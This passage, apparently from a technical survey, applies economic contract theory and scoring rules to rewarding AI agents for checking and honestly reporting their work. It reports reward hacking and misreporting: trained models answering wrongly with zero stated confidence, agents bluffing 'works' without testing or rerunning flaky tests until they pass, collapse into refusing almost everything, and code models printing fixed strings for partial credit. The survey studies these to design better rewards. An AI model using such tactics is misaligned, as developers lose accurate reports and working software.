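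Wu's main model assumes that the agent starts with no idea of the answer, but the result also holds when the agent's initial belief and the errors are both normally distributed. If the principal values unspent money, a cutoff is still best for normally distributed errors, provided the agent is risk-neutral, zero precision costs nothing, and each further gain in precision costs at least as much as the last.

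### Training language models on the Brier score

Several groups have trained language models on rewards built from the Brier score, mainly to correct overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence r. It earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared gap between r and that result. A model that is right with probability p and says so expects

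p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true confidence.

The reward for a right answer is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. This appears to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone answered almost no questions correctly and had a Brier penalty close to zero.

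Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic rule cannot simply replace the Brier term. Under the logarithmic rule, a model whose best answer has an even chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 from that answer, but it earns 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using a modified form of GRPO, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only on whether its answers were right. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart:

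| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance a right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 with the first reward and 0.21 with the second.

These results concern calibration, which can be perfect without any checking. A coding agent that always says 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero. Running the noisy test would leave that error at zero but raise the last measure in the table from 0.5 to 0.74. That measure therefore comes closer to showing whether a model has learned anything about its own answer. In this experiment, however, the model had no further evidence to gather. The prompt supplied all the paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions Damani and colleagues had removed one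 or both of the relevant ones. The improvement must come from judging the supplied evidence better.

Response length is the closest measure of effort. The Brier-trained model wrote an average of 249 tokens, or word fragments, against 92 for the model trained on correctness alone. Most of the difference seems to come from the instructions. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, it wrote 224 tokens, but its calibration error fell only to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens, and its error was still only 0.09.

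*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an even simpler reward for choosing among fixed options. The model draws an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, the resulting training step is exactly half the step from optimizing the Brier score directly. The only feedback required is whether the chosen option was right. Like the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this one scores how well a model judges the evidence it already has.

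Search agents, by contrast, choose how much evidence to gather. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained such agents with GRPO to search a copy of Wikipedia, answer a question and state their confidence. They saw a weakness in the full-strength Brier reward because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. One of their remedies cuts the weight on the Brier term to a third, so that every right answer earns at least 2/3 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

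This remedy also weakens the reason to check. For a coding agent that hands over the same program either way, the noisy test is worth 0.015 at full weight and 0.005 at a third of that weight. Xuan and colleagues got their best results from another reward, which weights the confidence terms for right and wrong answers separately and guarantees that right answers earn more than wrong ones. This reward is proper only if the two weights are equal.

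Xuan and colleagues report that their agents' calibration error fell by up to 68% and that their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved by up to 17%. The only other measures they list for these tests are accuracy and the Brier score. None of the four counts searches, so the improvement could come from searching more or from reading the same results more carefully.

A preliminary experiment gives some reason to suspect that agents misread what they find. Xuan and colleagues compared a small model that answered from memory with a version trained to search, on questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.88 without search and 0.95 with it. In the theory, a check must sometimes lower the agent's confidence, because the agent's possible beliefs after checking must average out to its prior belief. An agent that becomes more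 confident whatever it finds gains much less from checking, even under the best scoring rule.

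## What should an agent earn for reporting failure or admitting ignorance?

A search agent can end a task by giving an answer or admitting that it found none, and a coding agent can likewise report "works" or "not confirmed". If reporting failure or uncertainty earns too little, the agent does best to bluff, but if it earns too much, the agent does best to report it without searching or checking, or without even attempting the task.

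Most tests of language models give too little credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives models real programming problems and counts a solution only if it passes the unit tests. When a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because an agent whose search fails still gains by guessing.

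Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9. Adding 9 to every score and dividing by 10 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.9 for "I don't know". On a scale from 0 to 1, a confidence target of t is therefore equivalent to a guaranteed score of t for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer.

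This argument shows which answer earns the most under each scoring scheme, but not what a model learns when the scores change. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again says that accuracy-based evaluation is at fault for rewarding unwarranted guesses. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. It is harder to decide how much the model should earn for abstaining, especially if it could have reduced its uncertainty by working harder.

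### Taking away the middle option

One way to make an expert investigate is to rule out noncommittal advice. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies a principal and an agent who agree about which decision is best in every state. Only the agent can investigate. It bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the principal, so it investigates too little.

In his example, the state is H, M or L, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and each state has one suitable action. Each party loses 0 if the action is suitable, 4 if it is one step off and 16 if it is two steps off. An agent that hasn't investigated picks the middle action and loses 3 on average. Learning the state would remove that loss, so it is worth 3 to the agent.

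If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent loses 7 on average, because it may pick the wrong extreme. An informed agent loses 1 on average, because it has no suitable action when the state is M. Learning the state is now worth 6 to the agent, twice as much as before.

The ban also does some harm, since both parties lose 4 whenever the state is M. Without the ban, the agent chooses uninformed and the two lose 6 in total. With it, the agent investigates before choosing, and they lose 2 plus the cost of the investigation. If the investigation costs less than 3, the agent would investigate anyway, so the ban is worthwhile only when the cost is between 3 and 4.

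In Szalay's general model, the action is a number, and the best ban covers a range around the action an uninformed agent would choose. In one worked case, the ban rules out about 4.5% of possible actions when every state is equally likely, and about 17% when nearly all the probability lies at the two extremes. If the agent responds to money but the principal cannot pay according to results, the principal should pay less for middle actions instead of forbidding them. Szalay's examples of people barred from middle actions include judges, who must convict or acquit even when the evidence is unclear.

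The coding agent's safe report resembles the middle action, but lowering the reward for it encourages testing only if the agent would otherwise give that report without testing. If the agent would otherwise bluff, lowering the reward weakens its reason to test.

*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that a change in an agent's options makes all information more valuable exactly when it makes the agent's expected payoff more convex in its belief. Szalay's ban on the middle action does this only around some beliefs. If his agent starts out 90% sure of H, with the other 10% on M, learning the state is worth 0.4 when the middle action is available. It is worth nothing under the ban, because the agent would take the action suited to H in either state.

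### Paying for findings without encouraging exaggeration

So far the safe report has been a single option, but findings often come in degrees. In *Contracting for Research*, Häfner and Taylor (2018) study a client who hires a researcher to find out whether a project is good, then decides how much to invest. The researcher could pocket the research money and invent a finding, so the client pays a reward when the project's outcome supports the report.

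That reward gives the researcher a reason to exaggerate. Reporting a stronger positive finding leads the client to invest more, which makes success, and therefore the reward, more likely. Suppose a large investment raises a good project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and a bad project's from 0.2 to 0.4. The client makes the large investment only if the researcher reports a strong positive finding, and pays the researcher 1 if the project succeeds. A researcher with a weak finding, who thinks the project is 60% likely to be good, expects 0.38 from reporting it honestly and 0.64 from calling it strong.

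The client can restore honesty by adding a fixed payment of between 0.26 and 0.29 for weak findings. If the payment were higher, a researcher who is 90% sure that the project is good would start to understate the finding. In Häfner and Taylor's best contract, the fixed payment is also largest for the weakest findings, where the temptation to exaggerate is greatest, and falls to zero for the strongest finding the client will accept.

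These payments are expensive, partly because a researcher who did nothing can claim a weak finding and collect one. The client can reduce them by treating all findings above a certain strength alike. A researcher then gains less by exaggerating, so the client can lower the fixed payment for every weaker finding. The client loses some information about the strongest findings, but Häfner and Taylor show that the saving always justifies at least a little of this pooling. They also show that any contract that reduces the report to yes or no can be improved by one that lets the researcher report degrees of strength up to a limit.

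Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, find that agents want to overstate their findings when the project is expensive and understate them when it is cheap. The principal should then ignore extreme recommendations on expensive projects and mild ones on cheap projects.

Häfner and Taylor recommend paying scientists for weak findings as well as strong ones, mostly in ways that don't depend on the outcome. Otherwise they have a reason to search their data until something looks significant. A coding agent could similarly rerun an unreliable test until it passed. It would also have a reason to exaggerate if reviewers examined its work less closely when it sounded confident.

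If the principal can see how a rejected project turned out, it can also pay for correct refusals. Keppo and Li assume that a venture capital firm can often see this, because a company it turned down may later raise money elsewhere or go public. Their best contract rewards "invest" when the return is high and "pass" when it is low. It needs at most three levels of pay, one of which is zero.

In symmetric cases, a single bonus for extreme results is enough. In the paper's numerical example, a good investment returns 2 with probability 0.6, and 1 or 0 with probability 0.2 each. For a bad investment, the probabilities of 2 and 0 are swapped. If the firm pays a bonus for "invest" only when the return is 2, and for "pass" only when it is 0, an analyst who judges the investment correctly gets the bonus 60% of the time, and one who misjudges it gets the bonus 20% of the time. If the firm also paid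 when the return was 1, these figures would be 80% and 40%. The gap is 40 points either way, so the incentive to judge correctly is the same, but the stricter rule costs the firm less. A developer whose rewards are only numbers would gain nothing from that saving.

Keppo and Li's contract, like Gromb and Martimort's, pays experts when events confirm their advice. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, shows that this is generally not the best rule when the answer is a number. Suppose a program is expected to run for 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4, and the agent takes an equally precise measurement and gets 16. The best estimate is then 13, halfway between 10 and 16. The principal should plan for 13 but pay the agent if the true time turns out to be close to 16.

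This is because a more careful measurement makes the truth more likely to lie near it, and that probability rises by the largest proportion at the measurement itself. In this example, for the same average payment, rewarding the agent when the truth is close to 16 gives it twice as strong an incentive to improve its precision as rewarding it when the truth is close to 13. The payment must also be higher for more surprising measurements, or the agent would shift its report towards 10, where the truth is more likely to be. The payment for a measurement of 16 that proves right must be about three times the payment for a correct measurement of 10.

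Köhler's contract has no upper limit on payments, so it would not fit a capped reward. It also assumes that the principal knows the agent's cost of effort and can therefore work out how precise the measurement is. If the principal is very unsure of that cost, paying for confirmed advice can be better, because the agent then reports a usable estimate rather than a raw measurement of unknown quality.

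The V-shaped rule for the coding agent similarly separates findings from advice, because it leads the agent to report "broken" after a failed noisy test even though the program probably works.

### When the agent reports on its own work

Analysts and forecasters usually report on things they did not make, but a coding agent reports on its own program, so it can also influence whether the program works. It can make no effort and then truthfully report that the program does not work.

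Suppose doing the work costs the agent k, after which the program works with probability q. Without the work, it certainly doesn't. A perfect test costs c, as before. With no penalty for false claims, the agent's average rewards after costs are:

| What the agent does | Average reward | s = 0.4 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and gives the safe report | s | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.90** |
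| Works and claims "works" without testing | q − k | **0.80** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Works, tests and reports the result | q + (1 − q)s − c − k | 0.79 | **0.82** | 0.84 |

The last three columns use q = 0.9, c = 0.05 and k = 0.1, with the best choice in bold. When the agent earns 0.4 for the safe report, it works but bluffs. At 0.7 it works and tests, and at 0.9 it does neither.

Testing does at least as well as bluffing if s is at least c/(1 − q), the same limit as before. Working and testing does at least as well as doing nothing if q(1 − s) covers the cost of both, which sets an upper limit. Together, the conditions are

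c/(1 − q) ≤ s ≤ 1 − (c + k)/q.

With the numbers above, s must lie between 0.5 and about 0.83. The range narrows as the work becomes more expensive:

| Cost of the work (k) | Lowest s | Highest s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When k is above 0.4, no fixed safe payment gets this agent both to work and to test. In general, a safe payment of s = q − k supports the most expensive test. At that payment, the agent will run a test that costs up to (1 − q)(q − k).

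A single safe payment also has to cover tasks of different difficulty. At s = 0.7, an agent with the same costs works and tests when its chance of success is between 0.5 and about 0.93. It doesn't try harder tasks, even those where its chance of success is 0.4. Its reports of failure are all true, but the developer loses the programs it would have written if it had tried.

A penalty for false claims avoids part of this problem, because it lowers the minimum safe payment but not the maximum. With a penalty of 0.5, any safe payment s from 0 to 0.83 works in the example, so the developer can keep it low.

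The scale of Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets matters for the same reason. In the original form with t = 0.9, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false claim loses 9 points, so the coding agent gains nothing by giving up. If the developer rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 while the costs of working and testing stay the same, "I don't know" earns 0.9 and the agent does best to give up at once.

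### Repairing the V-shaped rule

The V-shaped rule works much worse when the agent can avoid the work. At q = 0.9 it pays 1 for a correct "broken", so an agent that does nothing can report "broken" and earn the maximum every time. An agent that does the work and runs a perfect test earns only 0.2 on average, before costs. The agent therefore has a strong reason not to write the program at all, even though this rule gives the strongest reason to check.

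The Brier score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that does nothing and states a zero chance that the program works earns 1, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues' reward for correct answers closes the same loophole.

A similar addition repairs the V-shaped rule. The developer can pay a bonus whenever the program works, whatever the agent reports. This leaves the incentive to test unchanged, but it takes up part of the permitted range, so the developer must shrink the other payments to stay under the cap. For k = 0.1, the following payments do the job:

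| Report | Original: program works | Original: program broken | Repaired: program works | Repaired: program broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Works" | 0.11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Broken" | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Under the repaired rule, the agent earns 0.80 if it does nothing. It also earns 0.80, after the cost of the work, if it works and then gives either report without a test. If it works and runs the noisy test, it earns about 0.838 before the cost of the test, so it will pay up to 0.038 for the test. That is less than the 0.048 it would pay under the original rule if the work were already done, but more than the 0.029 it would pay under the best fixed safe payment of 0.8.

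The repaired rule gives an agent 0.11 more for reporting "broken" when the program actually works. This rewards the work, because only an agent that has done it can hand over a working program. An agent that has seen a test fail still prefers to report "broken", because that report then earns about 0.87 on average, compared with 0.60 for "works".

### When the information comes before the work

In the examples so far, the test comes after the work. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) study the reverse order in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*. The agent can buy information before choosing a contract from a menu, and then takes a hidden action that affects the outcome. The principal sees only the chosen contract and the outcome, and cannot fine the agent.

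One of their examples is a television producer who can pay for market research before choosing between two scripts. There is a 70% chance the research finds that subscribers prefer shows with a woman in the lead. If it does, script A has an 80% chance of being a hit and script B a 50% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 40% and 30%. Script A costs more to make, and the company wants it only if the research is favourable.

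Suppose script A costs the producer 1, script B costs nothing and the research costs 0.1. The company pays a bonus for a hit and nothing otherwise. If the bonus is below about 3.8, the producer skips the research and makes script B. If it is above about 6.7, the producer also skips the research but makes script A. Between these limits, the producer does the research and follows it. A bonus for good results can therefore lead the producer to gather information and use it, but here too the bonus can be too low or too high.

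Papireddygari and Waggoner prove that any menu of contracts in this setting is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, because choosing a contract reveals what the agent believes about the outcome, just as stating a probability does. The best rule has a pointed shape like the V if the agent only gathers information, and a single contract is enough if it only chooses an action. For an agent that does both, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the cheapest menu.

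A coding agent is in the producer's position when it reads a codebase before deciding how to attempt a task, or tests a draft before deciding whether to repair it. This doesn't apply when it tests a program it can no longer change.

### Paying for refusals in training

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with several different rewards for refusing to answer. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search Wikipedia up to 20 times before answering a question or replying "not enough information". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. In every run, training also used another model's score for how well the agent cited its evidence.

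They trained the agent from two starting points. In one, reinforcement learning began directly from the original model, which they call training from scratch. In the other, a "cold start", the model first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model. They then varied what the agent earned for refusing:

| Starting point | Payment for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong | Right when it answered |
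|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| From scratch | Varies with difficulty | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 59.1% |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Cold start | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 74.7% |
| Cold start | Varies with difficulty | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

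The figures are averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. As Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, both agents almost always answered when there was no reward for refusing, and they were wrong nearly half the time.

When training started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing made the agent refuse almost everything. It could have done far better, since the agent that got no reward for refusing was right about half the time. The collapse happened because even 0.05 stands out during training when every other attempt at a question fails. The cold-start agent, which could already search well, didn't collapse even when the reward for refusing was 0.8. It became more cautious, but less than that reward called for. An agent that answers only when it is at least 80% sure should be right in at least 80% of its answers, and this one was right in 74.7%.

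Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets a different payment for each question. They first measure the share of attempts, p, that an agent trained without the option of refusing gets right. The basic payment for refusing is then

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Lower values make refusing less attractive. At γ = 0.2, the setting behind the results in the table, refusing earns about 0.02 on a question with p = 0.9, 0.13 at p = 0.5 and 0.45 at p = 0.05. The method also compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share it expects. If the agent refuses too often, the payment falls and can become negative. If it refuses too rarely, the payment rises.

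With the cold start, this method reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% and right answers by 2.3 percentage points. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it reduced right answers by 6.4 points. The varying reward therefore worked better, although the starting point mattered more for whether training succeeded at all.

It is less clear that linking the payment to difficulty prevented the collapse. On the hardest questions the basic payment is 0.45, nine times the fixed payment that led the other agent to refuse everything. The correction for excessive refusals is a more likely explanation, since it makes refusing less rewarding as soon as the agent starts to refuse too often.

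An agent that knows only its chance of success, p, on each question should also make the same decisions under the formula as under a suitable fixed payment. Under the formula, it should answer when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. At γ = 0.2, that cutoff is about 0.245, the same as under a fixed payment of 0.245. The two rules differ in how much the agent loses by choosing wrongly, and in what it should do when a particular search goes unusually well or badly.

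Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried a related idea on models that answer without searching. They started with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above one half. They proposed changing the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempted answers to that question that are right. This leaves the cutoff at one half but makes abstaining more attractive on hard questions and less attractive on easy ones.

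Adding this abstention reward directly to the training reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points and barely improved abstention. On hard questions, the larger abstention reward raised the group's average reward and so weakened the credit that GRPO gave to the rare right answers. Pan and colleagues then applied the adjustment only to the abstaining attempts, after GRPO had calculated its scores. This version kept accuracy almost unchanged and beat the original reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions. The advantage is small, and each result comes from a single training run.

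Neither experiment measured whether rewarding refusals made agents check more. Zhang and colleagues' main measures count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so a refusal after a thorough search counts the same as one after no search. Their formula also gives a smaller reward for refusing as the agent becomes more reliable, whereas hidden checking requires a larger one. At a success rate of 0.9, the basic reward is 0.02, far below the 0.5 that the coding agent needs before it will run its test. Such a low reward discourages needless refusals on easy questions, but it also gives the agent almost no reason to find out when a usually reliable answer is wrong.

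## How should one grade cover many checks or a long search?

So far the agent has had one question to answer and one check to run. A real coding task may have ten requirements that can each fail separately, or a single bug that takes hours to find. Training often gives only one score for the whole task, at the end.

### What averaging does to the incentive

Suppose a program has n features, each equally likely to work or be broken, and the agent gives a verdict on each. The obvious grade is the average of n separate scores, so no single verdict can change the grade by more than 1/n.

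Li and colleagues give an example in which averaging the scores for n features removes most of the incentive to read the program. Reading it once settles each feature with probability 1/n and reveals nothing about the others, so on average it settles one. Knowing that answer raises the feature's expected score from 1/2 to 1, so the total expected gain from reading is only 1/(2n) in the average score.

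Now suppose the agent chooses which one feature counts. If the reading settled any feature, the agent picks a settled one and scores 1. Otherwise it guesses and scores 1/2 on average. The gain is half the chance of settling at least one feature, or ½(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ), which never falls below about 0.316.

| Number of features | Gain from reading: average of all scores | Gain from reading: agent's best feature |
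|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.326 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.317 |

Averaging gives a weak incentive here because most of the grade depends on features the agent learned nothing about. If the reading settled every feature, both grades would give a gain of 1/2. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, separate scoring weakens the incentive by a factor proportional to n.

In their classroom example, students mark each other's proofs against a list of common mistakes, and the instructor scores each student only on the entry with the highest expected score, given the student's report. This rule is optimal when the student's possible beliefs are symmetric around the starting belief. Otherwise it achieves at least an eighth of the best rule's gain.

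The drawback is that the agent has a reason to be right about only one item. This does little harm in the example, because a single reading covers everything. An agent that can check each feature separately would check one, report it and skip the rest.

### Three separate checks

Hartline and colleagues study this harder case, in which each item has its own check with its own cost. One of their grades, the *threshold rule*, gives full marks if the agent submits at least a certain number of verdicts and all of them are right, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent may leave items blank, but if it knows too few answers to reach that number, it has to guess, and each guess halves its chance of full marks.

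Take three features, a maximum grade of 1, and checks that either reveal the answer or reveal nothing. The table gives the highest cost per check at which the agent would plan to make all three:

| Grade | Checks always reveal the answer | Checks reveal it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three scores | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Full mark for one right verdict | 0 | 0.063 |
| Full mark for two | 0 | 0.156 |
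| Full mark for three | 0.292 | 0.099 |

When the checks always work, an agent that makes none of them guesses all three answers correctly one time in eight. Making all three raises its expected grade from 1/8 to 1, or by 0.292 per check. That is close to the 0.333 per check that the developer could cover if it saw the checks and paid for them directly. When the checks work only half the time, requiring three right verdicts is too strict, because even an agent that makes every check earns the full mark only 42% of the time. Requiring two instead supports almost twice the cost that averaging does.

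However, the all-or-nothing grade can discourage an agent from making any checks. With perfect checks, the first adds 0.125 to the expected grade, the second 0.25 and the third 0.5. If the effort of each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.15 from its grade, an agent that weighs one check at a time never starts, although all three together are well worth making. Under the average, every check adds 0.167, so the agent makes them all. A training method that improves behaviour in small steps might also fail to start checking under the all-or-nothing grade, but that is an inference.

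An agent can also decide after each check whether to run the next one. Suppose each check reveals an answer half the time and costs 0.1, and the full mark requires two right verdicts. The agent stops once it knows two answers, so it skips the third check a quarter of the time. If each check costs 0.15, the agent also gives up when the first two reveal nothing, so it skips the third half the time overall.

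### Many checks

Hartline and colleagues' other grade is a *truncated sum*. It adds up separate scores, shifts the total so that an agent that knows nothing gets half the maximum, and cuts off any part outside the permitted range. Suppose there are 100 checks, each costing 0.01 and revealing an answer 2% of the time. Separate scores would need a maximum of 1 each, or 100 in total. The agent would reach that total only by finding all 100 answers, and it will find about two. A truncated sum can motivate the agent to do the same checks with a maximum of 11, because the total hardly ever reaches the limit.

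This works when the agent has many low-cost checks, so its total score is fairly predictable. With a maximum of 1, Hartline and colleagues use it for checks whose chance of yielding an answer is more than 22 times their cost. For higher-cost checks, they mostly use a threshold of one right verdict. They prove that the better of the two grades always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible grade's value. This guarantee is too loose to be very informative about any particular task, but it means the loss cannot keep growing with the number of checks.

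For an agent that decides as it goes, the only assumption is that it never stops when one more check would be worth its cost. A threshold of one right verdict suits such an agent, because every check is worth its cost until the first answer is found. The agent then stops, so the designer must keep the list short. If the chances of an answer across the list add up to at most 0.55, the agent completes the list at least 45% of the time. The guarantee becomes 1/561.

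These results assume that each check either settles an item or reveals nothing. For a single item, a check that reveals the answer 4% of the time is as easy to motivate as one that always moves the agent's belief from 0.50 to either 0.52 or 0.48. If each check costs 0.01, a threshold of one right verdict gets the agent to plan 17 checks of the first kind. By Hartline and colleagues' bound, no grade between 0 and 1 can get it to make more than four of the second kind, however many items there are. An agent that does nothing can make up such small changes of belief, and they look almost the same as real ones. Skimming ten files for signs of trouble may be closer to the second kind of check than running ten tests is.

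### Partial credit in training

Developers who train models to write code also choose between averages and thresholds. They can reward a program only if it passes every test, or reward the fraction of tests it passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on three models, with all other training settings held constant. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the fraction led to faster progress early on, but the final results were close. Given one attempt per problem, the model solved 40.9% of the test problems after training on the fraction and 40.6% after training on all-or-nothing. Given 16 attempts, it solved 55.6% and 57.6%, respectively. A smaller Qwen model did better with the all-or-nothing reward, solving 46.4% on one attempt, compared with 44.2% with the fraction.

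Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did give GRPO more varied rewards to learn from, since almost half the attempts in the groups that affected training earned between 0 and 1. But passing more tests often did not mean that a program was closer to correct. Some programs passed most of the tests by brute force, while others passed few but needed only a small fix. When no program in a group passed every test, the updates from partly successful programs tended to cancel out.

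*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, also lists rewarding the fraction of tests passed among its unsuccessful approaches. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), partial credit for passing tests up to a given input size made the reward smoother but did not raise the final solve rate. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a worse outcome. Programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer received a reward of 0.2, and the models learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

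These experiments based rewards on the program, not on whether the agent knew if it worked. They give some reason to doubt that finer-grained credit helps in general, but none of them measured checking. We can still only infer from the theory that an average would weaken a model's reasons to check and that a threshold would strengthen them.

### How long to keep looking

An agent searching for one bug must decide when to stop. As in the earlier bug hunt, searching costs 0.2 per hour and finds a bug, if there is one, at a rate of one per hour. Suppose the agent starts out 70% sure that there is a bug and becomes less sure the longer it searches without finding one. At the end it reports "bug" or "no bug", and the grader, who knows the truth, pays 1 for a correct "no bug" and r for a correct "bug".

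When its belief in a bug has fallen to b, another moment of searching brings in b × r per hour on average and costs 0.2. The agent therefore stops when b reaches 0.2/r, so a higher r keeps it searching longer. But a higher r also makes it more tempting to report "bug" at the start without searching at all:

| Pay for a correct "bug" (r) | Longest search | Belief in a bug when it gives up |
|---|---|---|
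| 0.43 | 0.98 hours | 0.47 |
| 0.65 | 1.66 hours | 0.31 |
| 1 | does not search | n/a |

The first row is the V-shaped rule with its tip at the starting belief. This rule is best for a single check but not here, because the reward also has to motivate the agent later, when its belief has changed.

Could the grader do better by asking for reports during the search and changing the payments over time? Li and Libgober compare the longest search that any such schedule can motivate with the longest that one final report can. They find that one final report does equally well in any of these situations:

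- An unsuccessful search leaves the agent's belief unchanged, because evidence turns up equally often whether or not the bug exists.
- Whatever evidence the agent finds settles the question, as in the example above.
- Only one kind of evidence can turn up, such as signs of a bug but never signs that the code is sound. This holds even if the evidence is inconclusive.

When the evidence is inconclusive and all of one kind, the best final rule may include a middle option that pays something whether or not there is a bug, although Szalay advises removing middle options. The prospect of that payment helps get the agent started, and a report that is cautious given the agent's early belief may be bold once that belief has changed.

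Payments that change over time are strictly better when evidence for either answer can turn up, none of it is conclusive, and an unsuccessful search slowly pushes the agent towards the answer it already thought more likely. In Li and Libgober's numerical example, a changing schedule can sustain a ten-period search at a cost of up to 0.0495 per period, compared with 0.0408 for one final report.

In the best schedule, the payments for reassuring evidence may fall over time but never rise. If they rose, the agent could wait and then invent a finding. With a single final report, the grader cannot make these payments fall, because an agent that finds something late can claim the terms meant for an early finding.

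Gerardi and Maestri (2011), in *A Principal-Agent Model of Sequential Testing*, look for the cheapest contract that gets an agent to keep testing until it finds proof or reaches a deadline. This contract pays nothing until the end, and then only if the agent's report matches the truth. If the agent discounts future income, the payment for a correct positive report rises over time, but too slowly to make up for the discounting, so an agent with proof gains nothing by holding it back. Without discounting, the payment is the same at every date.

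Suppose a bug exists with probability 0.5, and each test costs 0.05 and finds an existing bug half the time. Without discounting, their formulas give:

| Most tests allowed | Pay for a correct "bug" | Pay for a correct "no bug" | Average cost of the testing | Agent's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

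After four failed tests, the agent is only 6% sure that there is a bug, so it needs a large prize to run the fifth, and a reward capped at 1 is too small. A principal that cares about money also stops the testing earlier than it would if it could see it, because each extra test raises the surplus it has to leave the agent.

The training objective described earlier is the average reward of a whole rollout, with no discounting. Both papers therefore suggest that one grade at the end is enough if the agent is looking for a conclusive failing test. If it is collecting inconclusive evidence in both directions, Li and Libgober's result favours asking for verdicts during the rollout and rewarding some of the later ones less. Both suggestions are inferences, since none of the training experiments above varied when the agent reported.

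Progress reports may also be unnecessary when the grader can see the final success. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a scientist working on a drug that might not be viable. Before any success, the scientist may privately see a promising result, which proves that the drug is viable. The firm would like to pay less after such a result, because a confident scientist needs less encouragement. But the scientist would then hide the result to keep the higher bonuses.

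The best contract therefore ignores reported findings and pays only for success, with bonuses that depend on the date. The bonuses rise during a research stage, then drop to a level so low that only a scientist with a promising result keeps working. They can start lower because a scientist who makes a finding early can spend the rest of the research stage working for bonuses that more than compensate for the effort. A later finding leaves less of that stage, so the bonuses must rise to keep the scientist motivated.

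The result holds even if the scientist can prove a finding but can also conceal it. It suggests that rewarding a coding agent for reporting promising intermediate results adds nothing when the grader can test the finished program. This is also an inference, and a weaker one, because the firm adjusts the bonuses in order to save money.

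## What if the grader cannot see the truth?

The scoring rules so far base the reward on whether the program works, which assumes that the grader always finds out. In practice, the grader may have only a test suite that misses some faults, or may have time to examine only a few reports.

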